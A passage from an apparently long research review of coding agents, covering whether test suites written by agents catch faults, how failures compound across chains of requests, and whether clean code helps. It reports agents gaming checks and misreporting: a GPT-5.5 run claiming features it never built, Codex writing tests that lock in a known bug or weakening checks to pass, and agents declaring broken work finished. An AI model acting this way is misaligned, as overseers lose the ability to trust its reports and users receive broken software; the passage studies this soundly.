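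Ma and colleagues checked these verdicts by disabling library code. In one Claude run, they made the library's column-resizing method do nothing, left the rest alone and reran the 29 resizing tests. Twelve failed, so the demo had been relying on the library. The same change in a GPT-5.5 run left all 29 passing, because the demo was using its own copy. They repeated the check on all 12 parts they had classed as unused, and the number of passing tests never changed. As controls, they disabled three parts that the audit had found in use, and the number fell each time.

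The table gives the score of each run, followed in brackets by how many of the four parts were absent or unused.

| Model | No tests | Tests, with caution | Tests, without caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

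Seven of the 11 near-perfect runs had at least one absent or unused part. One GPT-5.5 run delivered only an application in a single 1,758-line file, with no library. The agent still said in its closing message that it had implemented reusable table components, sorting, selection and resizing.

GPT-5.5 left parts of the library missing or unused in all five runs in which it used the tests, whereas Claude did so in two of six. Both of Claude's cases came in runs without the caution, but with three runs per condition this could be chance, and the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. Claude included unit tests and a file for publishing the library in all three of its runs without the tests, but included neither in its six runs with them, even when the library was intact.

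This was one task in one harness, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does. The tests were also easier to satisfy this way because they graded a demo the agent had written. Ma and colleagues rightly argue that interface components can only be tested inside an application, but the grader can supply that application, as they did for the runs without tests. The Python tests in *NL2Repo-Bench* import the library directly, which rules out this particular shortcut.

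### Writing tests from a specification

People who want new software often have no test suite to give the agent, so the agent would have to write one. Egashira and colleagues measured how well agents write complete test suites for 165 open-source command-line applications from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. The agent received a detailed specification of each application but not the program itself.

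The researchers graded each test suite on two measures. Validity is the share of its tests that pass on the correct program. The mutation score is the share of mutants, copies of the program with one planted fault each, that the suite "kills". A suite kills a mutant if at least one of its valid tests fails on it.

For example, suppose a program sorts the lines of a file, with an option for reverse order, and an agent writes five tests for it. Four pass on the correct program, and one fails because the agent expected the wrong output, so validity is 80%. The researchers make four mutants: one ignores the reverse option, one crashes on an empty file, one drops repeated lines and one puts numbers in the wrong place. If the four valid tests detect only the first two mutants, the mutation score is 50%. The invalid test is excluded because a test that fails on every program would appear to detect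 every mutant.

Six models wrote test suites, mostly in their vendors' own harnesses. The last column of the table shows how well the same agents did when they wrote the program instead of the tests.

| Model | Mutation score | Validity | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
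| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The best agent's tests were nearly all correct, yet they missed almost half of the faults. Egashira and colleagues' conclusion that agents can build software they cannot verify is somewhat too strong, because the columns measure different things. A program can pass most reference tests by getting the common behaviour right, but a mutant differs from the correct program in one narrow respect. 73% of the mutants fail only one reference test, in suites with a median of 679 tests. Real faults often affect more than one behaviour, so the agent's tests might catch a larger share of them.

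The agents often missed faults because they had not tried the right combination of inputs. For instance, the code-search tool ast-grep can search several files at once, and one mutant ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault with a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tested the command with only one file. Sol's suites were also about 80% smaller than the reference suites. Opus's were only 9% smaller but still missed many faults, so writing more tests would not be enough by itself.

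When Egashira and colleagues gave Sol the working program as well as the specification, validity rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score barely changed, going from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could now look up the correct output for any input, but it still had to decide which inputs to try. More reasoning had a larger effect on the mutation score, which was 31.3% at the low setting and 46.5% at the highest one tested.

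The quality of the specification mattered a lot. For 30 applications with extensive documentation, the researchers replaced their own specifications with the developers' documentation. Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, and it wrote 40% fewer tests. The comparison favours the researchers' specifications, because they derived these from the reference tests and designed the mutants to break behaviour that the specifications described. Even so, it suggests that the main results are optimistic for a project with only ordinary documentation.

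### Writing tests for existing code

Agents do better when they can read the code they are testing. For *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked agents to write new ones. The projects were split equally between Python, C++ and Rust and had up to 10,000 lines of code. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Cursor with Grok 4.6.

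The researchers automatically introduced up to 120 small changes into each project, such as reversing a comparison or replacing a plus sign with a minus, and counted how many the tests detected.

| Mutation score by project size | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 lines | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 lines | 81.7% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
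| 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| All projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |

On average, all three agents outperformed the human-written tests, but their lead shrank as projects grew. Codex scored slightly below the human tests on the largest projects, and even those are small by commercial standards. All three agents scored highest in Python and lowest in C++, where Claude Code's score fell from 89.1% to 74.6%. The human tests followed the same pattern, falling from 70.6% to 53.7%, so the gap between languages is not specific to agents.

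These scores are much higher than those in *TestSuiteBench*, but the tasks are very different. Pasternak and colleagues let the agents see the code and used simple mechanical faults, whereas Egashira and colleagues withheld the code and designed each fault to break a single requirement.

The agents also reached their scores with different numbers of tests. Claude Code wrote an average of 299 per project and Codex wrote 47. To find tests that checked nothing, Pasternak and colleagues replaced the body of every function with a stub that did no real work, and counted the tests that still passed. By this measure, empty tests were about as common in the agents' suites as in people's, making up 13.5% of Claude Code's tests, 12.3% of Cursor's and 8.1% of Codex's, compared with 10.7% of the human tests.

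A test based on existing code can also require incorrect behaviour. In the geometry library geometer, a function returned twice the correct area of a circle. Codex identified the error but still wrote a test that required the wrong answer, 8π instead of 4π for a circle of radius 2. It had a reason to do so, because its instructions prohibited changes to the program and required the whole suite to pass. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 Codex runs and found evidence of this or similar problems, such as weakening a check until it passed, in 11.1% of them.

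The mutation score doesn't reveal this problem, because it measures whether tests detect changes to the current code. A suite can therefore score highly by checking that the code keeps its current behaviour, including its bugs. An agent building something new needs tests based on the requirements, and writing those is the harder task in *TestSuiteBench*.

Feedback on the tests themselves may help a little. In 55.7% of the runs, Codex did not try to measure which lines its tests executed. On 41 projects, the researchers told it to list all source files first, work out expected results independently of the program's output, and check for untested lines at the end. The mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%, though they ran the new prompt only once per project.

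Translating a good test suite is not a reliable substitute for writing one. Pasternak and colleagues translated 50 of the C++ projects into Rust and asked agents to translate the human-written tests as well. The average mutation score fell from 55.9% for the C++ tests to between 48.9% and 51.4% for the translations. The translated suite detected a smaller share of faults than the original in 55% of projects. Suites that agents wrote from the Rust code alone nearly always did at least as well as the translated ones.

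### Outdated tests that still pass

Even a good test suite becomes less useful if nobody updates it when the program changes. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced TEBench, a benchmark of 314 past changes to 10 Java projects, in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*. For each change, they gave an agent the new code with the old tests and asked it to update the tests. They compared its edits with those the developers had made.

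One change altered how jsoup, a library for processing web pages, indents its output. Several tests that compared the output with an exact text failed immediately. Shang and colleagues call such tests breaking. Another test removed line breaks before comparing, so it still passed but could not detect whether the new indentation was right. They call this a stale test. The developers also added a test for a situation that no existing test covered, an example of a missing test.

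Shang and colleagues scored the agents with F1, which combines the share of the agent's edits that matched the developers' edits with the share of the developers' edits that the agent also made. They tested seven combinations of harness and model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026. The average F1 was 59.9% for breaking tests, 52.9% for missing tests and 35.8% for stale tests. All seven combinations did worst on stale tests, and their overall scores were within four points of each other.

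The agents changed only about 42% of the stale tests, even though the prompt warned that passing tests were not enough. This figure probably overstates the problem, because Shang and colleagues counted a passing test as stale whenever the developers had edited it, and some of those edits may have been optional. An agent also got no credit for a stale test if it left that test alone and checked the same behaviour in a new one.

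The agents usually ran the suite, looked at what failed and fixed it, which still explains much of the gap between breaking and stale tests. A stale test never fails, so an agent working this way has no reason to open it. The agent then gets a passing result for behaviour the test no longer checks, much as some agents did with TestPrune.

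## Long chains of requests with and without outside checks

A test that passes without checking the right behaviour lets a mistake into the code. On a single task, the mistake affects only that task, but an agent that works unattended for hours or days builds its next change on top of it.

### How small risks compound

If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. A 20-step job succeeds about 54% of the time when p is 97% and about 36% of the time when p is 95%, so lowering the success rate of each step by two points lowers that of the whole job by about 18 points.

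The formula doesn't account for how one mistake affects later steps. Suppose an agent fails 5% of steps while the code is correct and 10% once the code contains an unnoticed mistake. The chance of a perfect 20-step run is still 36%, because the higher rate applies only after the first failure. But the chance of failing the 20th step rises from 5% to about 8%, and the expected number of failed steps rises from 1 to about 1.4, so an agent that corrects some of its mistakes along the way has more to correct.

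In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's time-horizon data. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a human, each agent's success rate has a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Its 80% time horizon is about a third (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)) of its 50% time horizon. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, which would mean that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

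The constant-risk model fitted METR's data reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered within the margin of error of the predicted third. Across models, METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a somewhat larger gap than constant risk predicts. Gus Hamilton then fitted curves with an extra parameter, which is 1 if the risk is constant and lower if the risk falls during a task. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the risk probably falls.

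In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) showed that time-horizon curves cannot support that conclusion, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% risk of failure per step and the other half have a 1% risk. The average risk is 5.5% on the first step. By the 21st step, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is about 2.2%, although no task has become safer. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate changes in risk within a task from differences between tasks, and found signs that the risk rises within a task for five frontier models. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and it did not hold consistently in a newer release of METR's data.

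Tests of agents on other kinds of work suggest that compounding a constant risk of failure per step is a reasonable first approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves for agents making business decisions, and the constant-risk curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the success rate could stay near 100% up to a certain length and then drop sharply.

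### Twenty requests in a row

Grading every step shows directly when failures occur. Cuadron and Gupta did this with BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request corresponds to one or more consecutive commits in which the developers changed both code and tests. A language model wrote the specification for each request from the developers' tests, without seeing their code. The median specification has 493 words, and the median change by the developers covers 73 lines in three files. The researchers kept a chain only if the developers' own changes passed every hidden test at all 20 stages.

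The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code from the previous one. It can run programs and write tests, but it isn't told that the request is part of a chain. Hidden tests grade the code after each request, and the next request follows regardless of the result. Ten models attempted every chain eight times in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Chains completed | Chains with no failure at any point | Chains in which a working feature broke | Requests completed |
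|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
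| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

On average, the models completed 51% of chains, meaning that the final code passed all the hidden tests. Just under 40% of chains had no failure at any point, so agents repaired some of their mistakes by the end.

Compounding the error rate per request closely predicts the share of perfect chains. In chains with no mistakes so far, Claude Opus 5.5 made a mistake on about 2.8% of requests. Over 20 requests, that rate predicts 56.8% perfect chains, and the actual share on the model's first attempts was 55.7%. The predictions for all ten models were 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points too high.

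For every model, the risk was at least as high in the last five requests of a chain as in the first five. For Opus 5.5, it rose from 1.9% to 3.5%. Easier chains stay perfect for longer, so the average risk should have fallen if the risk within each chain were constant. So the risk within a typical chain probably grew, perhaps because there were more existing features to break.

The models also tended to fail on the same chains and requests. On the first attempt, all ten models failed in 44 chains, and all ten completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, each group would contain fewer than one chain on average. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. The formula describes the average over many projects, but the outcome of any one project depends heavily on whether it contains one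 of these difficult requests.

### Requests alone and inside a chain

Cuadron and Gupta report that the models complete 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 66% to 84% of requests in chains. Most of this gap arises because a request in a chain counts as completed only if the agent also fixes any earlier hidden-test failures that existed when the request began.

Suppose an agent misses one requirement in request 5, never fixes it, and does everything else correctly. Requests 5 to 20 then all count as incomplete. The agent's completion rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, even though it made only one mistake.

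Across 55,545 graded requests, 73% ended with every test passing. Another 18% left an old failure in place without adding a new one, and about 9% caused a new failure. Agents avoided new failures in about 91% of requests inside chains, which is a fairer figure than 73% to compare with 95%.

Earlier mistakes may not explain all of the remaining gap of about four points. The 95% comes from requests that started from the developers' code, at points in each project's history where the agent's own version had also passed every test. This selection may have favoured easier requests.

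### Agent code that passes the tests

Agents might do worse in chains because their code is harder to extend than the developers', even when it works. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave each agent the same request on two versions of a project. The developers had written the earlier changes in one version, and the agent had written them in the other, retrying each request until its code passed the hidden tests.

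Across eleven models, the success rate on the agent's own code ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, and was one point lower on average. The drop was statistically significant for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2.

So for most models, working agent code was about as good a starting point as human code. This is less certain for the other three, because small drops in success rate also compound over a chain. If a model's success rate fell from 95% to 92% on every request, the share of chains it completed without a failure would fall from 36% to 19%.

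### Building on an unnoticed mistake

Unnoticed mistakes did more harm. Cuadron and Gupta took requests that five models had wrongly reported as finished and let each agent continue to the next request without telling it about the mistake. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake did not automatically count against the agent.

| Failure rate on the next request | After a request that passed | After an unnoticed mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, from developers' code |
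|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | Not tested |

The failure rate was about 18 percentage points higher after a mistake. Some of this difference arises because difficult requests tend to occur close together. Fable 5 failed 13.1% of the requests that followed its mistakes even when it started from the developers' correct code. After adjusting for this, the mistake itself added about 9 points for Fable 5 (not statistically significant), 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3.

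Failure rates rose further as mistakes accumulated. With two unrepaired mistakes in the code, the five models failed 28% to 39% of requests, and with five or more they failed 67% to 93%. These figures exaggerate the effect, because projects with many mistakes are also the hardest for agents.

In 44% of first failures in the main runs, the agent broke something that already worked. In most of these cases, the agent had added the broken feature itself in an earlier conversation.

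In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels written above a function to change how Python treats it. Two of them had to register the function as a command even when used alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function and did not mention using them alone. In a new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators came from the latest commit and decided that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them, all 41 application tests it could see passed, and it reported success. Two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

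The agents' own testing gave little protection. They ran tests before 97% of submissions in the main runs. Of the submissions whose last test run had passed, 8.3% still failed the hidden tests for that request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. This is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' finding that agents' test suites miss many faults.

### Keeping earlier tests in the repository

In an ordinary project, the developers would have saved the tests for request 8, and the agent could have run them while working on request 9. BOBA-Bench normally hides these tests. To measure the effect of hiding them, Cuadron and Gupta repeated their comparison of human and agent code with the tests for earlier requests visible and the tests for the new request still hidden.

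Visible tests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the two models with reliable data in both conditions. The gain was about the same on human-written and agent-written code. Some of it may come from names and conventions an agent learns by reading the tests, as well as from the warnings it gets by running them.

A gain of this size could matter a lot over a long chain. If visible tests raised the success rate on every request from 95% to 99%, the share of perfect chains would rise from 36% to 82%. This is only an illustration, since the researchers measured the effect on single requests that started from correct code. Still, it suggests that completion rates in BOBA-Bench are low partly because the agents lack the regression suite that a well-run project would have.

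### Other harnesses and model reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta found no gain from switching harnesses, which might have helped agents notice their mistakes without an outside check. They ran four models on 58 of the chains in Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi, and none of the twelve combinations completed more chains than the same model in mini-SWE-agent. The differences ranged from zero to a loss of 29 points, and five of the losses were statistically significant. These harnesses gave agents different tools, but none supplied the hidden test results.

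Using a second model as a reviewer did not solve the problem either. Each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones without knowing who had written them. Although the reviewers could write and run their own tests, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most reviewers were too lenient. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models caught more mistakes but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations. They were much more lenient towards their own work, accepting 68% to 82% of the wrong implementations they had written.

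Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but it accepted 77% of wrong implementations and rejected 8% of correct ones. At these rates, if 9 out of 100 submissions were wrong, it would catch about two of them and wrongly reject about seven correct ones. The task was harder than ordinary code review in one respect, because an agent had already considered every wrong implementation finished. But a reviewer in an unattended system would need to catch those same mistakes.

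### A message that something is wrong

An accurate outside check can help even if it gives very little information. Cuadron and Gupta reran the chains and told the agent that verification had failed whenever the tests for the requests so far did not all pass. The agent then had one chance to repair the code before the next request, without being told which test had failed or why.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. With the message, agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without it. The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. The share of chains in which a working feature broke also rose by 3 to 9 points, possibly because each repair started in a new conversation with no memory of the original work.

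After a successful repair, agents were no more likely to fail the next request than if the mistake had never happened. This evidence is limited because the mistakes that agents repaired may have been the easiest to fix. In a separate test, starting a new conversation on the broken code without the message did not help, so a fresh start alone does not explain the benefit. The researchers did not test a routine second look at every request, which might also find some mistakes.

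More specific information led to more repairs. In a related experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the bare message led to a repair in about 30% of cases, and naming the failing tests raised this to about 47%. Repeating the bare message after each failed repair, for up to eight rounds, raised the repair rate to 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Kimi K3, with most of the gain in the first four rounds.

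The check still helps if it raises some false alarms. When Cuadron and Gupta had it reject 10% of correct submissions, chain completion fell by at most two points compared with a perfect check. When it rejected 50%, most of the benefit disappeared. The agents seldom damaged correct code after a false alarm, but even rare damage accumulates over the 20 requests in a chain.

In all of these experiments, hidden tests caught every failure that the benchmark could measure. A real project would need its own tests, or a person who tries the software and notices the problem. The experiments did not measure how much a check still helps when it misses some mistakes.

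### Inherited failures in shorter sequences

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different benchmark. They assembled 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each running GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own.

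The agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap was 14 points (19.6% versus 33.6%). On the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the rates differed by only 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gaps.

Part of the 14-point loss comes from the scoring rule, which counts a failure left over from an earlier task against the agent again. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code was already failing at least one earlier test when the new task began. Agents fixed the old failures and completed the new task in only 1.9% of these cases. The old failures also interfered with new work, since the agents' success rate on new tasks was 7.6 points lower on this code even when the old tests did not count.

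One agent had to add a function that let unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, accept ordinary text. The agent lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. The next task asked for text input in another part of the library. The agent used the correct method and passed when it started from the developers' code, but it copied its earlier mistake and failed when it started from its own.

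When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared on the combined measure, which requires both old and new tests to pass. The agents scored 2.7 points higher on their own code than on the developers', with a 95% confidence interval from -0.5 to +6.1. Pan and colleagues' conclusion that this rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point holds for the combined measure but not for the new task alone. On the new task, the agents scored 1.1 points lower on their own code, and the interval includes a loss of up to 3.8 points.

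Some working code also caused trouble later. An agent had to make crontab, a library for scheduling jobs, work with Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` again, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed with the agent's version. Overall, among tasks that started from working code, 36 succeeded only from the developers' version and 53 only from the agent's, so such cases were not more common with the agents' code.

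The two studies found the same main source of harm, though their tasks differ considerably. The median instruction in Pan and colleagues' benchmark has 24 words, about a twentieth as many as a BOBA-Bench specification. Agents solved between 11% and 53% of first tasks. The shorter instructions may not be the main reason for these lower success rates, because the models also differ. With so many early failures, most later tasks started from broken code.

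### Isolated and consecutive pull requests

A benchmark that resets the code after every task cannot measure this harm. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much such resets raise scores. Its main comparison uses 80 pull requests from six Python projects, grouped into 15 sequences. Agents in OpenHands worked on each pull request separately, on a sequence of them in one continuing conversation, or on a whole sequence at once.

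| Pull requests completed, of 80 | Separately | In sequence | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.3% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 43.8% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.3% | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.8% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Working on pull requests in sequence lowered the scores by 7.5 to 22.5 points, even though the agents had an outside check. Whenever the tests failed, the system returned the error messages, and the agent could have up to three rounds of work on each pull request.

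Broken code caused only part of the loss. The agents kept the same conversation throughout a sequence, and they sometimes lost track of which request they were working on. One agent had to fix an error in how pandas, a data-analysis library, handles a common data format. It saw test output from an earlier request, mistook that request for the current one and implemented it again. Gemini 3 Pro reviewed 45 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and put 20 in this category. BOBA-Bench largely avoids the problem by starting a new conversation for each request, but the agent then forgets what it has already built.

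The sequence was also graded more strictly, because tests from earlier pull requests continued to apply. The effect of building on earlier agent work could therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. With only 80 pull requests, differences between individual models are uncertain. Shastry and colleagues found that agents' code tended to become more complex than the developers', but they did not test whether this complexity caused later failures.

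### What the hidden tests can miss

All three benchmarks define success as passing a fixed set of tests. A different design might fail those tests and still satisfy a user, and code that passes them might be too slow or confusing for that user. The tests also miss damage to features they do not cover, so agents may break more than the results show.

Flaws in the benchmark probably caused some of the failures in BOBA-Bench. Cuadron and Gupta used language models to examine 4,787 failed requests, and the models attributed 795 of them, about 17%, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. Nearly all of the failed requests were possible to complete, since another attempt or another model had passed 4,614 of them, but an agent could have passed by guessing a detail that the specification left out. No human had reviewed the specifications when the study appeared,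 whereas two people checked every instruction in Pan and colleagues' benchmark.

The specifications could also make agents look better than they would with ordinary requests. The model that wrote them had read the hidden tests and was told to name every function the tests call and describe the behaviour they check. Few users write requests with that much detail.

The agents may also have seen some of the code before, since nearly all the changes in BOBA-Bench are older than the models' training cutoffs. Given the beginning of a change, Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 reproduced the rest almost word for word in 14% to 19% of cases. They did not complete significantly more chains in the projects they had memorised, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a benefit of several points.

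The chains are also less demanding than their 20 consecutive steps might suggest. After the first request, about 73% of requests use something that an earlier request added, but only 29% use something added by the request immediately before. The projects are small, with a median of about 1,200 lines of code at the start of a chain. Mistakes might spread further in a larger system whose parts depend more closely on each other.

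Finally, all three benchmarks use Python, which normally reports an undefined name only when the program reaches that line. In languages such as Rust, a compiler checks names and types before the program runs. This check would have caught the undefined `xrange` in crontab without any tests, but not the missing line endings in unidiff.

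## Clean and messy starting code

Developers may call code good because it behaves correctly, is easy to read or has thorough tests. Code can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a program can produce the right output from a single 2,000-line function, and a neatly organised program can contain bugs or have no tests.

In BOBA-Bench, agents failed more often when they built on incorrect code and less often when they could see the tests for earlier requests. The effect of readable structure is harder to isolate. Cuadron and Gupta found that working code written by agents was about as good a starting point as developers' code, and so did Pan and colleagues, but the two kinds of code may have been similarly readable. Measuring this effect directly requires a clean and a messy version of the same program, with the same behaviour and tests.

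### Building matched repositories

Such pairs rarely exist, so Trivedi and Schmitt built six for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). They measured cleanliness with SonarQube, a program that flags rule violations such as duplicated logic and overly complex functions. Three pairs began as clean projects belonging to the researchers' employer, SonarSource, and the other three as open-source projects with many violations.

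To degrade a clean project, one agent got the code to build and its tests to pass, and another explored the project and marked the folders worth changing. A third agent then copied logic, merged small functions into larger ones and added dead code. It reran the tests after each round, and the pipeline rejected any round that broke them. To clean a messy project, an agent fixed the violations SonarQube listed, one module at a time, and used the tests to check that the program's behavior hadn't changed.

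The structure differed much more in some pairs than in others. In one SonarSource project, the messy version had more than six times as much cognitive complexity (a measure of how hard code is to follow) per line as the clean version. Cleaning the three open-source projects removed 72% to 88% of their rule violations but lowered their complexity by only 5% to 9%.

Trivedi and Schmitt then wrote 33 tasks, most of them in areas where the two versions differed strongly. In one task, for Genie, a system that launches jobs on computer clusters, the agent had to label each failed launch with the stage at which it failed. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself.

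The hidden tests used only each program's public interface, such as its commands, web addresses or published library functions. The clean version may use ten short functions where the messy version uses one long one, so a test that called one of the ten directly would fail on the messy version even if the new feature worked. The researchers also checked that their own solution passed the tests on both versions and that the unchanged code failed them.

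### Similar success at a slightly lower cost

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task ten times on each version, for 660 runs. It passed an average of 91.3% of a task's hidden tests on the clean code and 92.1% on the messy code. The table shows how the results on clean code differed from those on messy code.

| Type of task | Tasks | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
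|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes across several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Changes in one complex area | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Control tasks in unaffected code | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| All | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

The agent also produced 8.5% fewer output tokens. It returned to edited files less often in all six projects, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as a sign that it was less uncertain about its earlier changes. The 75% drop in returns on the control tasks means little because it comes from three returns on a single task.

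A task in BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java programs, shows how better structure can save tokens. The messy version handled every type of instruction in two functions, each several hundred lines long. In the clean version, each function passed the work to about ten named helper functions. The agent could search for the right name instead of reading a long function, and it used 35% fewer input tokens, although the files were no shorter.

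Cleaning can also spread code over more places. In one Genie task, the cleanup left the central logic unchanged but split the surrounding code into more functions. The agent used 8% more input tokens on the clean version than on the messy one.

The overall reduction in token use is uncertain because token use varied so much. In a typical group of ten runs of the same task on the same code, the highest input token count was about 2.5 times the lowest. The agent used fewer tokens on the clean version in 16 of the non-control tasks and more in 11, a split that could easily arise by chance. Token use also differed by 3.8% between versions on the control tasks, where the researchers expected no difference.

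To reduce this noise, Trivedi and Schmitt dropped runs that were more than 50% above or below the median for their group, 9.7% of the total. This filter may also have removed some of the runs in which messy code caused the most trouble.

Comments do not appear to explain the saving. The researchers evened out the comments in four of the pairs and repeated the tasks five times on each version. The clean version's relative token use hardly changed in two pairs. In the other two, where the amount of comments had differed a lot, its saving grew.

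The finding that success did not change also has limits. The agent passed more than 90% of the hidden tests on messy code, so cleaner code had little room to help. The researchers also tried a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but left it out of the analysis because it passed so few tests. They did not check whether the agent's changes broke the projects' existing tests, a likely harm of messy code.

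The cleaning and degrading also mainly changed the code's structure, and names may matter more. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an experiment by Le and colleagues in which uninformative names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising code from 87.3% to 58.7%. That experiment used single queries about short pieces of code, so the effect on an agent that can explore a repository and run tests is unknown.

SonarSource sells SonarQube, and its researchers chose the projects, built both versions and wrote the tasks. This conflict of interest is mainly a reason for caution about the token savings, because the company doesn't obviously benefit from a finding that clean code leaves the success rate unchanged.

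### Breaking code while tidying it

Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) found in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* that models made more mistakes in messy code. They measured messiness with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file has problems such as deep nesting or duplicated code. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the metric. The company considers files that score 9 or more healthy.

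The researchers collected 5,000 Python solutions to programming-competition problems, each 60 to 120 lines long. About half were healthy. The researchers asked models to refactor each file (improve its structure without changing its behaviour). Every file passed its tests beforehand, so a failure afterwards meant the model had broken something.

| Model or agent | Files attempted | Healthy files broken | Other files broken |
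|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 5,000 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
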